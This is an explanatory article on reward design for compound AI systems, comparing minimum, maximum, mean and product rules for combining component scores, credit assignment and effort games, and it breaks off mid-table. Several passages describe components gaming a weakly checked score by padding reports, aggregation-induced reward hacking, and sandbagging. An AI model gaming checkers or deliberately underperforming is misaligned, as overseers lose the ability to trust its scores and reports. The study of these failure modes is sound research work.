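# Rewarding a composite AI system by its weakest or its strongest component

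## Composite systems and the rules that turn many scores into one

A composite AI system does its work through several parts, each of which receives its own score. The research literature mostly uses the term "compound AI system". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, applies that term to any system that handles a task with multiple interacting components, including teams of agents and fixed pipelines of language-model calls. *Optimas* (2025), which presents a method for tuning such systems, defines them more formally as directed graphs without cycles. Each node is a component, which can be a language model, another machine-learning model, or a selector that decides which model to use. Each component works on the outputs of the nodes that feed into it, and one global reward function grades the final output.

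The most familiar composite systems are teams of subagents working on a shared task. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists whom the chief executive hires. They post on a message board, work on shared files and all train on one collective outcome. A composite system can also consist of several reviewers of a single output. *FACES* (2026), on chatbots for emotional support, gives each reply separate marks for how well it reads the user's state, its choice of strategy and the quality of the response, and each mark serves as a component score. The components can also be modules inside one model. A robot's controller might contain one network that recognises objects and another that plans movements, each with its own score but trained together in a single run. Such modules have a technical advantage because backpropagation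 (the calculation that traces an error back through a network's layers) can pass between them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* points out that it can't pass between separate agents that exchange text, so they need other training methods.

Reinforcement learning is the usual one. The system makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely. "Better" here means better than expected, and an attempt that does exactly as well as expected leads to no update, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward. Group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) presents under the name GRPO, gets this estimate from a group of attempts at the same problem. Each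 attempt's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, becomes its *advantage*, the number that sets the direction and size of the update. For example, four attempts with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If all four had the same reward, their advantages would be zero, however good or bad the attempts were.

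The same procedure works for teams. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) runs eight independent team attempts at each problem and compares whole teams with one another. It then assigns each team's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that any member of the team wrote. This requires a single score for each team attempt.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose three agents build a feature for a website. A programmer writes the code, a test writer writes the tests, and a security reviewer looks for holes. A checker scores each agent's own work between 0 and 1: 0.8 for the programmer, 0.7 for the test writer, 0.4 for the security reviewer. The 0.4 is a grade for the review (it missed most of the holes, say) and no verdict on the code. With s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the scores of n components, the main rules are these:

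| Rule | System reward | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.4 |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.8 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.633 |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.224 |

*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) uses the first three rules in exactly this form. Each of four simulated foragers is scored by the food it collects.

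Under the minimum and maximum rules, a single component, called the binding component, sets the reward. Here it is the security reviewer under the minimum rule and the programmer under the maximum rule. If the security reviewer's score improves from 0.4 to 0.5, the minimum rises to 0.5, the mean to 0.667 and the product to 0.28, while the maximum stays at 0.8. If the programmer's score improves from 0.8 to 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.4. Designers can also soften either rule so that the binding component has most of the weight and the others keep some.

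For scores between 0 and 1, the product never exceeds the minimum, and it falls as components are added. Ten components that each score 0.9 have a minimum and a mean of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35. A designer who multiplies scores therefore has to correct for team size before comparing a team of three with a team of ten.

All of these rules discard information. A mean of 0.633 could come from scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, or from 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and the difference matters for a website that holds customers' data. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a training failure to this loss of information: when different sets of scores are reduced to one number, optimisation drifts towards whichever scores are easiest to raise. They keep the weighted sum but shift its weights during training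 towards the scores that lag, fluctuate or have stopped improving. A practitioner's account, *What Broke & Why* (2026), attributes the problem to the sum itself. The reward it describes started with a score for correctness, added a bonus for grounding answers in retrieved evidence, and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. This produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but each term counted whether or not the answer was right, and the model exploited this.

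The minimum rule closes that gap, because high scores elsewhere can't make up for the lowest one. *FACES* argues that adding scores lets strong ones hide a weak one, while multiplying them all makes training too sensitive to noise. As a middle course, its reward first merges the scores for understanding the user into one, then combines that with the scores for strategy and response so that the total can never exceed the lowest of the three.

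The minimum and maximum rules require comparable scores. If the security checker scores more harshly than the others, so that its 0.4 represents work as good as their 0.7, the security reviewer's score can still set the overall score under the minimum rule. Under a mean, the harsh scoring lowers the average for every attempt alike and changes the ranking of attempts much less.

### Who receives the reward, and what it is for

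The rule determines the system's score, but which components train on that score is a separate decision. With a shared reward, every component trains on the system's score, so under the minimum rule the programmer trains on 0.4 although its own work earned 0.8. With individual rewards, each component trains on its own score, so the programmer trains on 0.8. Mixtures of the two are common. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent receives the team's reward times a fixed weight, plus a local reward. In the simplest version, the local reward depends only on whether the agent's output has a valid format.

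Jha and colleagues varied only this decision. In one task, four agents each hold a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent's reward depended only on its own list, teams succeeded 13% of the time. Sending out a number helps only the sender's teammates, so these agents learned not to share their numbers. In a second task, a maze search in which any agent could find the exit alone, the two kinds of reward did about equally well. The models were small and each condition had only one training run, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism is fairly clear.

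A shared reward can also reinforce bad contributions as much as good ones. In an experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), team members audit a body of documents for contradictions, and a member whose claims are all wrong receives the same team reward as the members who found the contradictions. Credit assignment is the general problem of deciding how much of a shared reward each component should train on. Zarov and colleagues do not try to solve it and give every token in the organisation the same advantage. Others estimate each component's contribution. One method, counterfactual credit, gives a component the difference between the actual reward and the reward the system would have earned with that component's contribution removed or replaced. A component's effort also depends on what it expects from the others.

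The remaining decision is how to use the reward. It can change the system's weights or only pick among finished outputs. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the same reward model (a trained model whose scores serve as reward) can be used both ways. The second use is called best-of-N, which means producing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose the website team has two finished versions of its feature. Version A scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and version B scores 0.6 three times. The minimum rule picks B, because B's lowest score is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. The other rules all pick A, though the products are close (0.224 against 0.216).

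Best-of-N takes a maximum over attempts, and it can be used with any rule for combining component scores within an attempt, including the minimum. "Rewarding the best" may therefore mean rewarding the best component within one attempt or the best of many attempts, which are largely unrelated. Best-of-N selection also leaves the weights unchanged. It can favour an output that happened to fool a checker, but it doesn't make the components more likely to produce such outputs later, whereas training may.

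### Scores and the quality behind them

All four rules work on component scores, the values that checkers give, but the designer cares about true quality, how good the work really is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a ground-truth reward function, which training should maximise but cannot access directly, from a proxy reward model, which stands in for it. Lambert, too, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

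Some components' scores can stray further from true quality than others. In the website team, the checker can run the programmer's code, and it can plant known bugs and count how many the tests catch. But suppose it checks the security review only by having a language model judge whether the report sounds thorough. The security reviewer is then a weakly checked component, meaning that its score can rise well above its true quality without anyone noticing.

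Gaming means raising a score without raising true quality. Suppose the security reviewer pads its report with confident boilerplate and its score goes from 0.4 to 0.9. The minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.7, because the test writer's score is now the lowest, and the maximum rises to 0.9, but the website is no safer than before. Zhang (2026) describes this kind of padding in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of language-model agents. When a judge scores the messages that agents send each other, the agents learn to write longer ones.

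Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. Here the security reviewer could have found nearly every hole but chose to report only a few. Its score of 0.4 may accurately measure the quality of the review. A better checker can close the gap that gaming opens between score and quality, but sandbagging makes the quality of the work lower than the component's ability. A checker that examines only the work cannot measure that ability, so a low score alone does not show whether the component could have done better.

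### Chains and searches

Which rule suits a system depends first on how the success of the whole depends on the success of its parts. A chain needs every part to work, while a search needs only one success. Jha and colleagues give formulas for both. If an agent needs a piece of information from each of N − 1 teammates, and each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, the agent gets all the pieces with probability q^(N−1). At q = 0.9, that probability falls from 73% for a team of four to 21% for a team of sixteen. If each of N agents searches alone and succeeds independently with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.3, that probability rises from 76% for four agents to over 99% for sixteen.

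If the website team's three scores are read as probabilities of success, the minimum and maximum rules have a fairly exact meaning. A chain succeeds only if all three components do, so the minimum, 0.4, is an upper bound on its chance of success. If the components succeed or fail independently, that chance is the product of the scores, 0.224. A search succeeds if at least one component does, so the maximum, 0.8, is a lower bound on its chance of success. With independence, that chance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.964. The mean is the expected share of components that succeed, and suits work whose pieces have value separately, such as a batch of unrelated questions.

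There is some evidence that teams of agents with fixed roles behave as chains, and that the product describes them better than the minimum does. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software team of five language-model agents (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester) and swapped a weaker model into one role at a time. Each swap lowered the share of the project that the team completed, and a weak engineer made the project fail outright. They then weakened several roles together. If teams followed Liebig's law of the minimum, under which the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth, the worst role alone would decide the result. In nearly every combination the team did worse than this law predicts, and multiplying the effects of the single swaps closely matched the results. The comparison used one pair of models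 and ten runs per set-up, and added the weak members in a fixed order, so it supports the product as a good description of this team and perhaps not much beyond it.

The same people working on the same material can form either a search or a chain, depending on their task. Three reviewers looking for a vulnerability in code form a search, because one find is enough to send the code back. They form a chain if each must instead certify that a different part of the code has no vulnerability.

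The choice of rule also depends on what the scores measure. In the sorted-list task of Jha and colleagues, the information forms a chain, since an agent can complete its list only after every teammate has sent a number. Yet their reward is the best outcome in the team, with a deduction for the tokens it used, which is essentially the maximum rule. This rule suits the task because the scores are for the agents' final answers and the team needs only one correct answer, even though that answer depends on messages from every teammate. They rejected a sum because it would give a larger team a higher reward merely for its size. They argue that an average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, and so encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agree.

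## How hard each component tries

When components share a reward, what one gains by working harder depends on how hard the others work, because the minimum rule counts only the lowest score and the maximum rule only the highest. Economists study the same problem in public goods, which people pay for separately but use together. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways of combining contributions: the minimum ("weakest link"), the maximum ("best shot") and the sum. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the comparison to computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several programmers and administrators. In his example, the defence of a city with a single wall of uneven height depends on the wall's lowest stretch, while the defence of a city with several walls depends on the highest wall.

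Each rule defines a game in which every player chooses an effort level and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. To keep the games simple, we assume for now that effort turns directly into quality and that the checker measures quality correctly.

### When the lowest effort sets the reward

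In the minimum effort game, each of n players pays c per unit of its own effort and gains b per unit of the lowest effort in the group, where b is larger than c:

payoff = b × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c × own effort

Suppose every player chooses an effort of 4. A player who moves up to 5 loses c, because the extra effort doesn't raise the minimum. A player who moves down to 3 saves c but loses b, because the minimum falls by one, for a net loss of b − c. Both moves leave the player worse off, so 4 is an equilibrium, and the same argument works for every other common level. The players would all prefer a higher level, since each gains b − c for every step they move up together, but a player who moves up alone loses c.

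The difficulty grows with the size of the group. In a simple case, each player either works or idles. A player who works loses c in effort, and everyone gains b if all n players work. If each of the others works independently with probability p, they all work with probability p^(n−1), so working is worthwhile only if b × p^(n−1) is larger than c. That means p has to exceed (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). With b = 2 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.50 for two players, 0.84 for five and 0.93 for ten. Lowering c helps small groups far more than large ones. If c falls to a tenth of b, the threshold drops to 0.10 for two players but only to 0.77 for ten.

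Components may also have different costs of effort. Varian showed that under the weakest-link rule, the component with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits the reliability of the whole system. Suppose success is worth 1 to each member of the website team, each unit of effort costs c, and an effort of x gives a success chance of 1 − e^(−x), so that each further unit adds less. A component that could count on the others would increase its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained, which happens at a success chance of 1 − c. If c is 0.1 for the programmer, 0.2 for the test writer and 0.6 for the security reviewer, whose work is the hardest, they would stop at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Since the lowest effort counts, the best equilibrium has a success chance of 0.4, and the programmer and test writer have no reason to go beyond it.

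That is too low for the team as a whole. The effort that maximises total benefit minus total cost depends on the average cost, which is 0.3, and gives a success chance of 0.7. A designer could reach 0.7 by doubling the reviewer's reward, because the reviewer would then stop at 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7 and the others would match it. So under the minimum rule it can make sense to give the largest reward to the component with the hardest job, even though its score is the lowest.

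This gap disappears when all players have the same costs. Varian shows that the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game is then also the best outcome for the group, however large the group is. The players still have to reach that equilibrium rather than one of the lower ones.

### When one worker is enough

The maximum rule gives the best-shot game. In the work-or-idle version, everyone gains b if at least one player works, and each player who works loses c. If exactly one works, that player earns b − c and would get nothing by stopping, while the others earn b and would lose c by joining in. There are n equilibria of this kind, one for each possible worker. The idle players are free-riding, which means that they benefit from someone else's work, but under this rule that is efficient because no effort is wasted.

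If the players have no way to settle who works, each can only work with some probability. In equilibrium, working and idling must then be equally good. A player who works earns b − c for certain. A player who idles earns b unless all the others idle too. If each player idles with probability q, the two are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody works is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With b = 2 and c = 1, that chance is 0.25 for two players, 0.42 for five and 0.46 for ten. In the group of ten, each player works only 7% of the time. Each extra player makes the others idle more, by enough to lower the chance that anyone works. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, likewise concludes that an organisation can become less reliable by assigning more people to a task that any one of them could do.

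To divide the roles, players need something that distinguishes them. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the example of two identical drivers who meet at a crossroads, where one must go and the other must stop. On their own, the best they can do is choose at random. A traffic light solves the problem by showing one driver green and the other red. Copies of one language model with the same prompt face the same problem, and a prompt that gives each copy a role can solve it in the same way.

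Varian expects the player with the best ratio of benefit to cost to do the work. In the website team that is the programmer, whose work would give a success chance of 0.9. But with the same numbers, his game has a second equilibrium, in which the test writer works alone and reaches 0.8. The programmer then gets 0.8 without working, and has no reason to work because raising the chance to 0.9 would cost about 0.23. So under the maximum rule, the component with the worse ratio can end up doing the work.

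Rules between the two extremes can be worse than either. Suppose five players succeed if at least three of them work. If everyone works with the same probability, one player's work matters only when exactly two of the other four are working, and the chance of that is never more than 3/8. So if working takes effort equal to half the benefit of success, a player always does better by idling. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* proves more generally that when all players work with the same probability and the effort is large enough relative to the benefit, idling is better than working at every threshold except one worker and all workers, whatever that probability is. Three fixed workers with known roles would still have reason to keep working, because success would require all three.

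### People in the minimum effort game

Theory alone can't predict which of the many equilibria a group will reach. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose efforts from 1 to 7 over several rounds. According to Crawford, each student received a fixed $0.60, so that nobody could lose money, plus $0.20 per unit of the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 per unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The students could not talk, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest effort.

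In the large groups, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached an effort of 1. The minimum was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third. When the experimenters then set the cost of effort to zero, 84% of the students chose 7 straight away, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the cost came back, 84% went down to 1 within five rounds. The students had evidently understood the game but were afraid of paying for effort that someone else's lower choice would waste.

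Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the highest effort. When students got a new partner every round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend, which suggests that fixed pairs succeeded partly because each student could influence the partner's later choices. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several such experiments. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had a minimum effort of 7, but only 18% of groups of three did. The minimum was 1 in 80% of groups of six and in all groups of eight or more.

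The collapse is specific to rewarding the minimum, which one hesitant player can lower. In another experiment that Crawford describes, players were rewarded according to the group's median effort, which one player hardly changes, and penalized for being far from it. Groups of nine settled at the first round's median and stayed there.

Weber also got some large groups to a high minimum. He started with two players and added others a few at a time until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the minimum in all the earlier rounds, several groups kept a minimum above 1, and some kept it at 7. When the newcomers had not seen the history, or when all twelve started together, every group ended at 1. Developers could try training a small team of agents first and then adding members, but the students' success depended on what they expected of one another and may not carry over.

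The order of moves also affects effort. If players act in turn and can see earlier moves, Varian's weakest-link game has only one equilibrium, and it is the best one, because the first player knows that the second will match any effort worth matching. Under the best-shot rule, acting in turn can make the outcome worse, since the first player may idle and leave the work to the second. Many composite systems are pipelines whose components act in turn. In theory, this should reduce idling under the minimum rule but not under the maximum rule.

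### What effort costs a trained model

All these results depend on c, the cost of effort. Effort has a cost for a person because working less leaves more time and energy for other things. A language model doesn't benefit from working less in this way, so its effort has a cost only if something in training creates one.

Tokens are the simplest example of effort. Long reasoning costs money, so developers often subtract a penalty for length from the reward, as Jha and colleagues do in their sorted-list task. Suppose the shared reward under the minimum rule is twice the lowest effort minus the team's total effort. When all n components work one unit harder, the first term rises by 2 and the penalty rises by n. The reward stays the same for a team of two, but any larger team gets the highest reward when everyone idles, so idling is no longer a failure of coordination. Under the maximum rule, each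 unit of effort from a single worker still adds 1 to the reward, whatever the team's size. A designer who uses the minimum rule and penalises the whole team's tokens therefore has to reduce the penalty per token as the team grows.

Limited capacity is a less visible constraint on effort. When modules share one network's weights, an update that improves movement planning in the robot controller may make object recognition slightly worse. The same tradeoff applies to separate models that share a fixed number of training steps. A third constraint arises when a component has another source of reward, such as the local reward for valid formatting in *Stronger-MAS*. If careful work makes format errors more likely, that reward discourages it.

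Without this cost (c = 0), the highest effort is never worse than any other, and the students in the zero-cost rounds almost always chose it. But a trained component doesn't reach that choice by reasoning. If a component doesn't set the minimum, its extra effort leaves the minimum unchanged, so training neither rewards nor punishes that effort, and the component's behaviour can drift.

The students held back because they doubted one another. A component in training needs no beliefs about its teammates, because its updates depend on the rewards of the attempts the system happened to make. Training can still lead to the same trap, because components rarely try harder at the same time. Suppose three agents all work at a low level, and each independently tries a higher one in 10% of attempts. All three do so together in only 0.1% of attempts, and for five agents the figure is 0.001%. When only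 one or two of the three work harder, the minimum doesn't rise, and if effort itself lowers the reward, those attempts score below average and training discourages them. Under the maximum rule, the reward can rise when any of the three tries harder, which happens in 27% of attempts.

Unlike people, components can also share weights. If one model plays all the roles, an update that makes it more careful in one role may make it more careful in the others too. In that case, the example above is too pessimistic because it treats the components as independent.

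Finally, the outcome depends on which payoffs the learning process compares. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, players meet in pairs and tend to copy a partner who got a higher payoff. The lower effort sets the benefit for both partners, but each player's own effort is subtracted from their payoff, so the harder worker always gets less and copies the other. Everyone ends at the lowest effort, even though students usually succeeded in pairs. A developer who kept the components with the highest payoffs in each team and replaced the rest would create the same pressure. Group-relative training of whole teams avoids this because it compares one team's attempt with another's and never compares teammates.

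### Idle agents in trained teams

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found idle agents in jointly trained teams, though the cause they identify is not a cost of effort in the usual sense. They studied ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A "meta-thinking" agent breaks the problem down and gives instructions, and a "reasoning" agent carries them out. Both are the same language model with different prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and every turn by either agent is trained on the same advantage.

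The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the probabilities for the next message changed. A small change meant the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent often returned a blank message or summarised what the other agent had written, and the meta-thinking agent did nearly all the work.

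Training also didn't improve accuracy. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%. These differences are only three and six problems, so they show little beyond the fact that training failed to help. The comparison with a single agent is more informative. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, a single model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.1% after ordinary group-relative training, while the trained pair scored 52.0%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 58.1% to 57.2%.

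Zhang and colleagues trace the idling to a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its number of turns, to keep long exchanges from dominating. Suppose two attempts begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Unless something else offsets this difference, the update favours whatever led to the short exchange. Early in training, exchanges with blank or copied messages were shorter, so the division reinforced them. It works much like an unintended penalty on each turn.

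The same weights of 1/2 and 1/4 should penalise a short failure more than a long one, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the formula also favours short exchanges among failed attempts by penalising them less. The bias towards short exchanges then holds only for successes, and how much idling it produces depends on how often the team succeeds.

To fix this, they removed the division by turns, added a reward for messages that influence the next message, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. The new system averaged 58.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 62.5% with the larger one, ahead of the single agent in both cases. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model's score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when they put the division by turns back, and to 45.3% when they took out the reward for influence instead, so the formula accounts for only part of the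 problem. A misleading message can influence the next one as much as a helpful one, so only the reward for the final answer distinguishes between them.

Varian predicts that players who move in turn will match each other's effort under the weakest-link rule. In this team only one agent ended up working, but the team was probably closer to a best-shot game, because both agents were the same model, either could have solved many of the problems alone, and the reward depended on one final answer. There is also no sign that the reasoning agent was sandbagging, since a bias in the updates is enough to explain its blank messages.

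### Paying a component for the difference it makes

A shared reward gives an idle component as much as a busy one, whereas counterfactual credit credits each component only for the difference it makes to the team's reward. Under the maximum rule, the website team's reward is 0.8. Without the programmer it would be 0.7, the test writer's score, so the programmer's credit is 0.1. Removing either of the other components would leave the reward at 0.8, so they get no credit.

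Under the minimum rule, the same calculation gives an absurd result. The reward is 0.4 with the security reviewer and would be 0.7 without it, so the reviewer's credit is −0.3. By this measure, the reviewer should leave, even though the website would then launch without a security review. The calculation treats a missing review as an unnecessary one. In a chain, a default contribution has to replace the missing part. If the default is an empty report that scores 0, removing any of the three components lowers the reward to 0, so each gets a credit of 0.4.

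Each component's credit depends on the default that replaces it. If the default for every component is an automatic scan that scores 0.2, each component's credit is 0.2. If the default scores 0.5 instead, the reviewer's credit is −0.1, which is now a sensible signal because the team would do better with the default than with this reviewer. The programmer and test writer get 0, because replacing either with the default leaves the minimum at 0.4.

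Counterfactual credits don't always add up to the reward, and under the maximum rule a component that contributed can get no credit. If the test writer also scored 0.8, the programmer and the test writer would each get nothing, since either could leave without lowering the maximum. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. It is the amount a component adds to the reward when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the components could join one at a time. Under the maximum rule, the security reviewer adds 0.4 when it joins first and nothing when it joins later. It joins first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.133.

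| Credit | Programmer | Test writer | Security reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rule, component removed | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Maximum rule, Shapley value | 0.383 | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.8 |
| Minimum rule, component removed | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Minimum rule, default of 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Minimum rule, Shapley value with default of 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.4 |

Under the maximum rule, the Shapley value gives every component some of the reward, with more going to those that score higher. Under the minimum rule with a default of 0, it splits the reward equally, because the team earns nothing until every component is present. An equal split is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show which component is holding the team back.

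The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. It needs the reward for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three components, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Removing one component at a time takes only one extra evaluation per component. If the component scores don't depend on one another, both methods need only arithmetic on scores that the checker has already produced. Usually the scores do depend on one another. For example, the test writer responds to the code, so it would have written different tests without the programmer, and the system has to run again to produce them. Zhang and colleagues consider exact Shapley values infeasible during training for this reason. As a substitute that takes less computation, their influence measure averages over similar messages in attempts the system has already made.

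Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested the simpler method on a team of two. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward for that solo answer. If the Solver was right both times, the Thinker gets 0, whereas a shared reward would have given it full credit. If the Solver was right alone but wrong after reading the Thinker's reasoning, the Thinker's credit is negative. The same method doesn't work for the Solver, because without it the team has no answer. The Solver trains on a mixture of the team's reward and the reward for its solo answer.

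With group-relative training, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (77.6% against 75.4% for one 7-billion-parameter model). Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, the same model scored 45.0% with counterfactual credit and 57.5% with the shared reward, while counterfactual credit raised another model's score from 25.0% to 35.0%. With a different training algorithm, counterfactual credit lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the counterfactual runs used more computation. On this evidence, the method may help a little, but it certainly doesn't help reliably.

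Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker after training to see whether the Solver had come to rely on it. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by 1.4 and 1.6 points for two larger ones, so the Thinkers were contributing, though not very much. The researchers report this test only for teams trained with counterfactual credit, so it doesn't show whether Thinkers trained with the shared reward would have contributed less.

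They also tried a scheme that takes less compute, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. The verdict on the final answer still determines most of each agent's reward, and the ratings adjust it slightly. The results were mixed too. A team of two different models scored 82.5% on the competition problems with this scheme, against 72.5% with a shared reward, but it did worse with the scheme on another test.

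A theorem in the same paper helps explain why the gains are modest. The Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting that answer's reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, though it can change how noisy the updates are. Under a shared reward, a useless Thinker's words become more likely after each success and less likely after each failure, and these changes cancel out over many attempts. Counterfactual credit prevents most of them. But the theorem compares counterfactual credit with a shared reward with nothing subtracted, and group-relative training already subtracts the group's average, which removes some of the same noise.

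The theorem also implies that counterfactual credit can't move a team out of a low-effort equilibrium in the minimum effort game. The amount it subtracts is the same whether a component works or idles, so the component gains exactly as much from working harder as it did before. If all the others make a low effort, a low effort is still its best reply, and every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium. Counterfactual credit does stop rewarding components that contribute nothing, and it can make learning less noisy.

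That requires giving each component a reason to work that doesn't depend on the others. Varian takes one possible reason from liability law. Under a negligence rule, a party whose effort falls below a set standard has to pay for the losses that a failure causes the others, and a party that meets the standard owes nothing. He shows that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to meet the standard. Lower equilibria remain, but the standard gives the players a level to agree on. A direct penalty of more than c for every unit by which a component's own effort falls short of the standard would go further, because reaching the standard would then be worthwhile whatever the others do. This requires the checker to measure each component's effort separately, and a weakly checked component such as the security reviewer could appear to meet the standard by padding its report.

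## Which component learns from the reward

A small improvement raises the reward only if it comes from the binding component, which has the lowest score under the minimum rule and the highest under the maximum rule. The gradient expresses this as one number per component, the rise in the reward per unit of improvement in that component's score. For the website team, with its scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the gradients are:

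| Rule | Programmer | Test writer | Security reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

When the reward is the product of the three components' scores, a small increase in one score raises the reward by that increase times the other two scores. Improving the weakest component therefore raises the reward most, but improving the others also raises it.

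If training follows the gradient, the minimum rule updates only the lowest-scoring component at each step. The security reviewer improves until it reaches 0.7, then updates alternate between it and the test writer, and the scores end up close together. Under the maximum rule, the programmer gets the update, which widens its lead and makes it even more likely to get the next one.

Ties complicate this slightly. If all three components score 0.6, none of them can raise the minimum alone, as in the minimum effort game, but any of them can lower it. Under the maximum rule, any of them can raise the reward alone, but none can lower it alone. The gradient has no single value at a tie, so backpropagation software follows a convention, such as giving the whole update to one of the tied components or splitting it equally. The choice of convention hardly matters when scores are finely graded, because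 exact ties are rare, but it matters more with a checker that only reports pass or fail, because ties then occur constantly.

Scores also vary between attempts, so more than one component can learn from the reward. Suppose the security reviewer has the lowest score in 90% of attempts and the test writer in the other 10%. Raising all of the reviewer's scores by a small amount then raises the average minimum by 90% of that amount, while raising the test writer's scores by the same amount raises it by 10%.

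### Reinforcing components that made no difference

When components share a reward, training updates all of them, including those whose scores did not determine the reward. Suppose the website team makes four attempts under the minimum rule, and the security reviewer always has the lowest score, with 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. These scores are also the team's rewards, so group-relative training gives every component advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the programmer scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in the same attempts, the update makes its best code less likely and its worst code more likely, although the programmer's scores did not affect the reward.

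If the quality of the code is unrelated to the quality of the review, such errors add noise at first but cancel out over many attempts, as they do for a useless Thinker, which is consistent with the programmer's gradient of 0. If the two are related, the errors don't and shouldn't cancel. For example, code that is easier to review may raise the reviewer's score, and the programmer then correctly learns from the shared reward to write such code.

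The noise gets worse as attempts get longer. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong tool call on the third turn can cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. In one software engineering set-up the survey cites, an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Counterfactual credit can remove some of this noise, but developers seldom apply it to individual messages. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's other survey, on teams of agents, explicitly estimates it at that level.

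### When each component passes or fails

The signal can also be too weak for the binding component itself. Take five components that each succeed independently with probability p, and a checker that reports only whether the system succeeded. If all must succeed, the system succeeds with probability p⁵. One component's success then makes a difference only when the other four succeed, which has probability p⁴. If any one success is enough, the system succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and one component makes a difference only when the other four fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁴. These two probabilities are also the gradients:

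| p | All must succeed: success rate | Gain per unit of one component's improvement | Any may succeed: success rate | Gain per unit of one component's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
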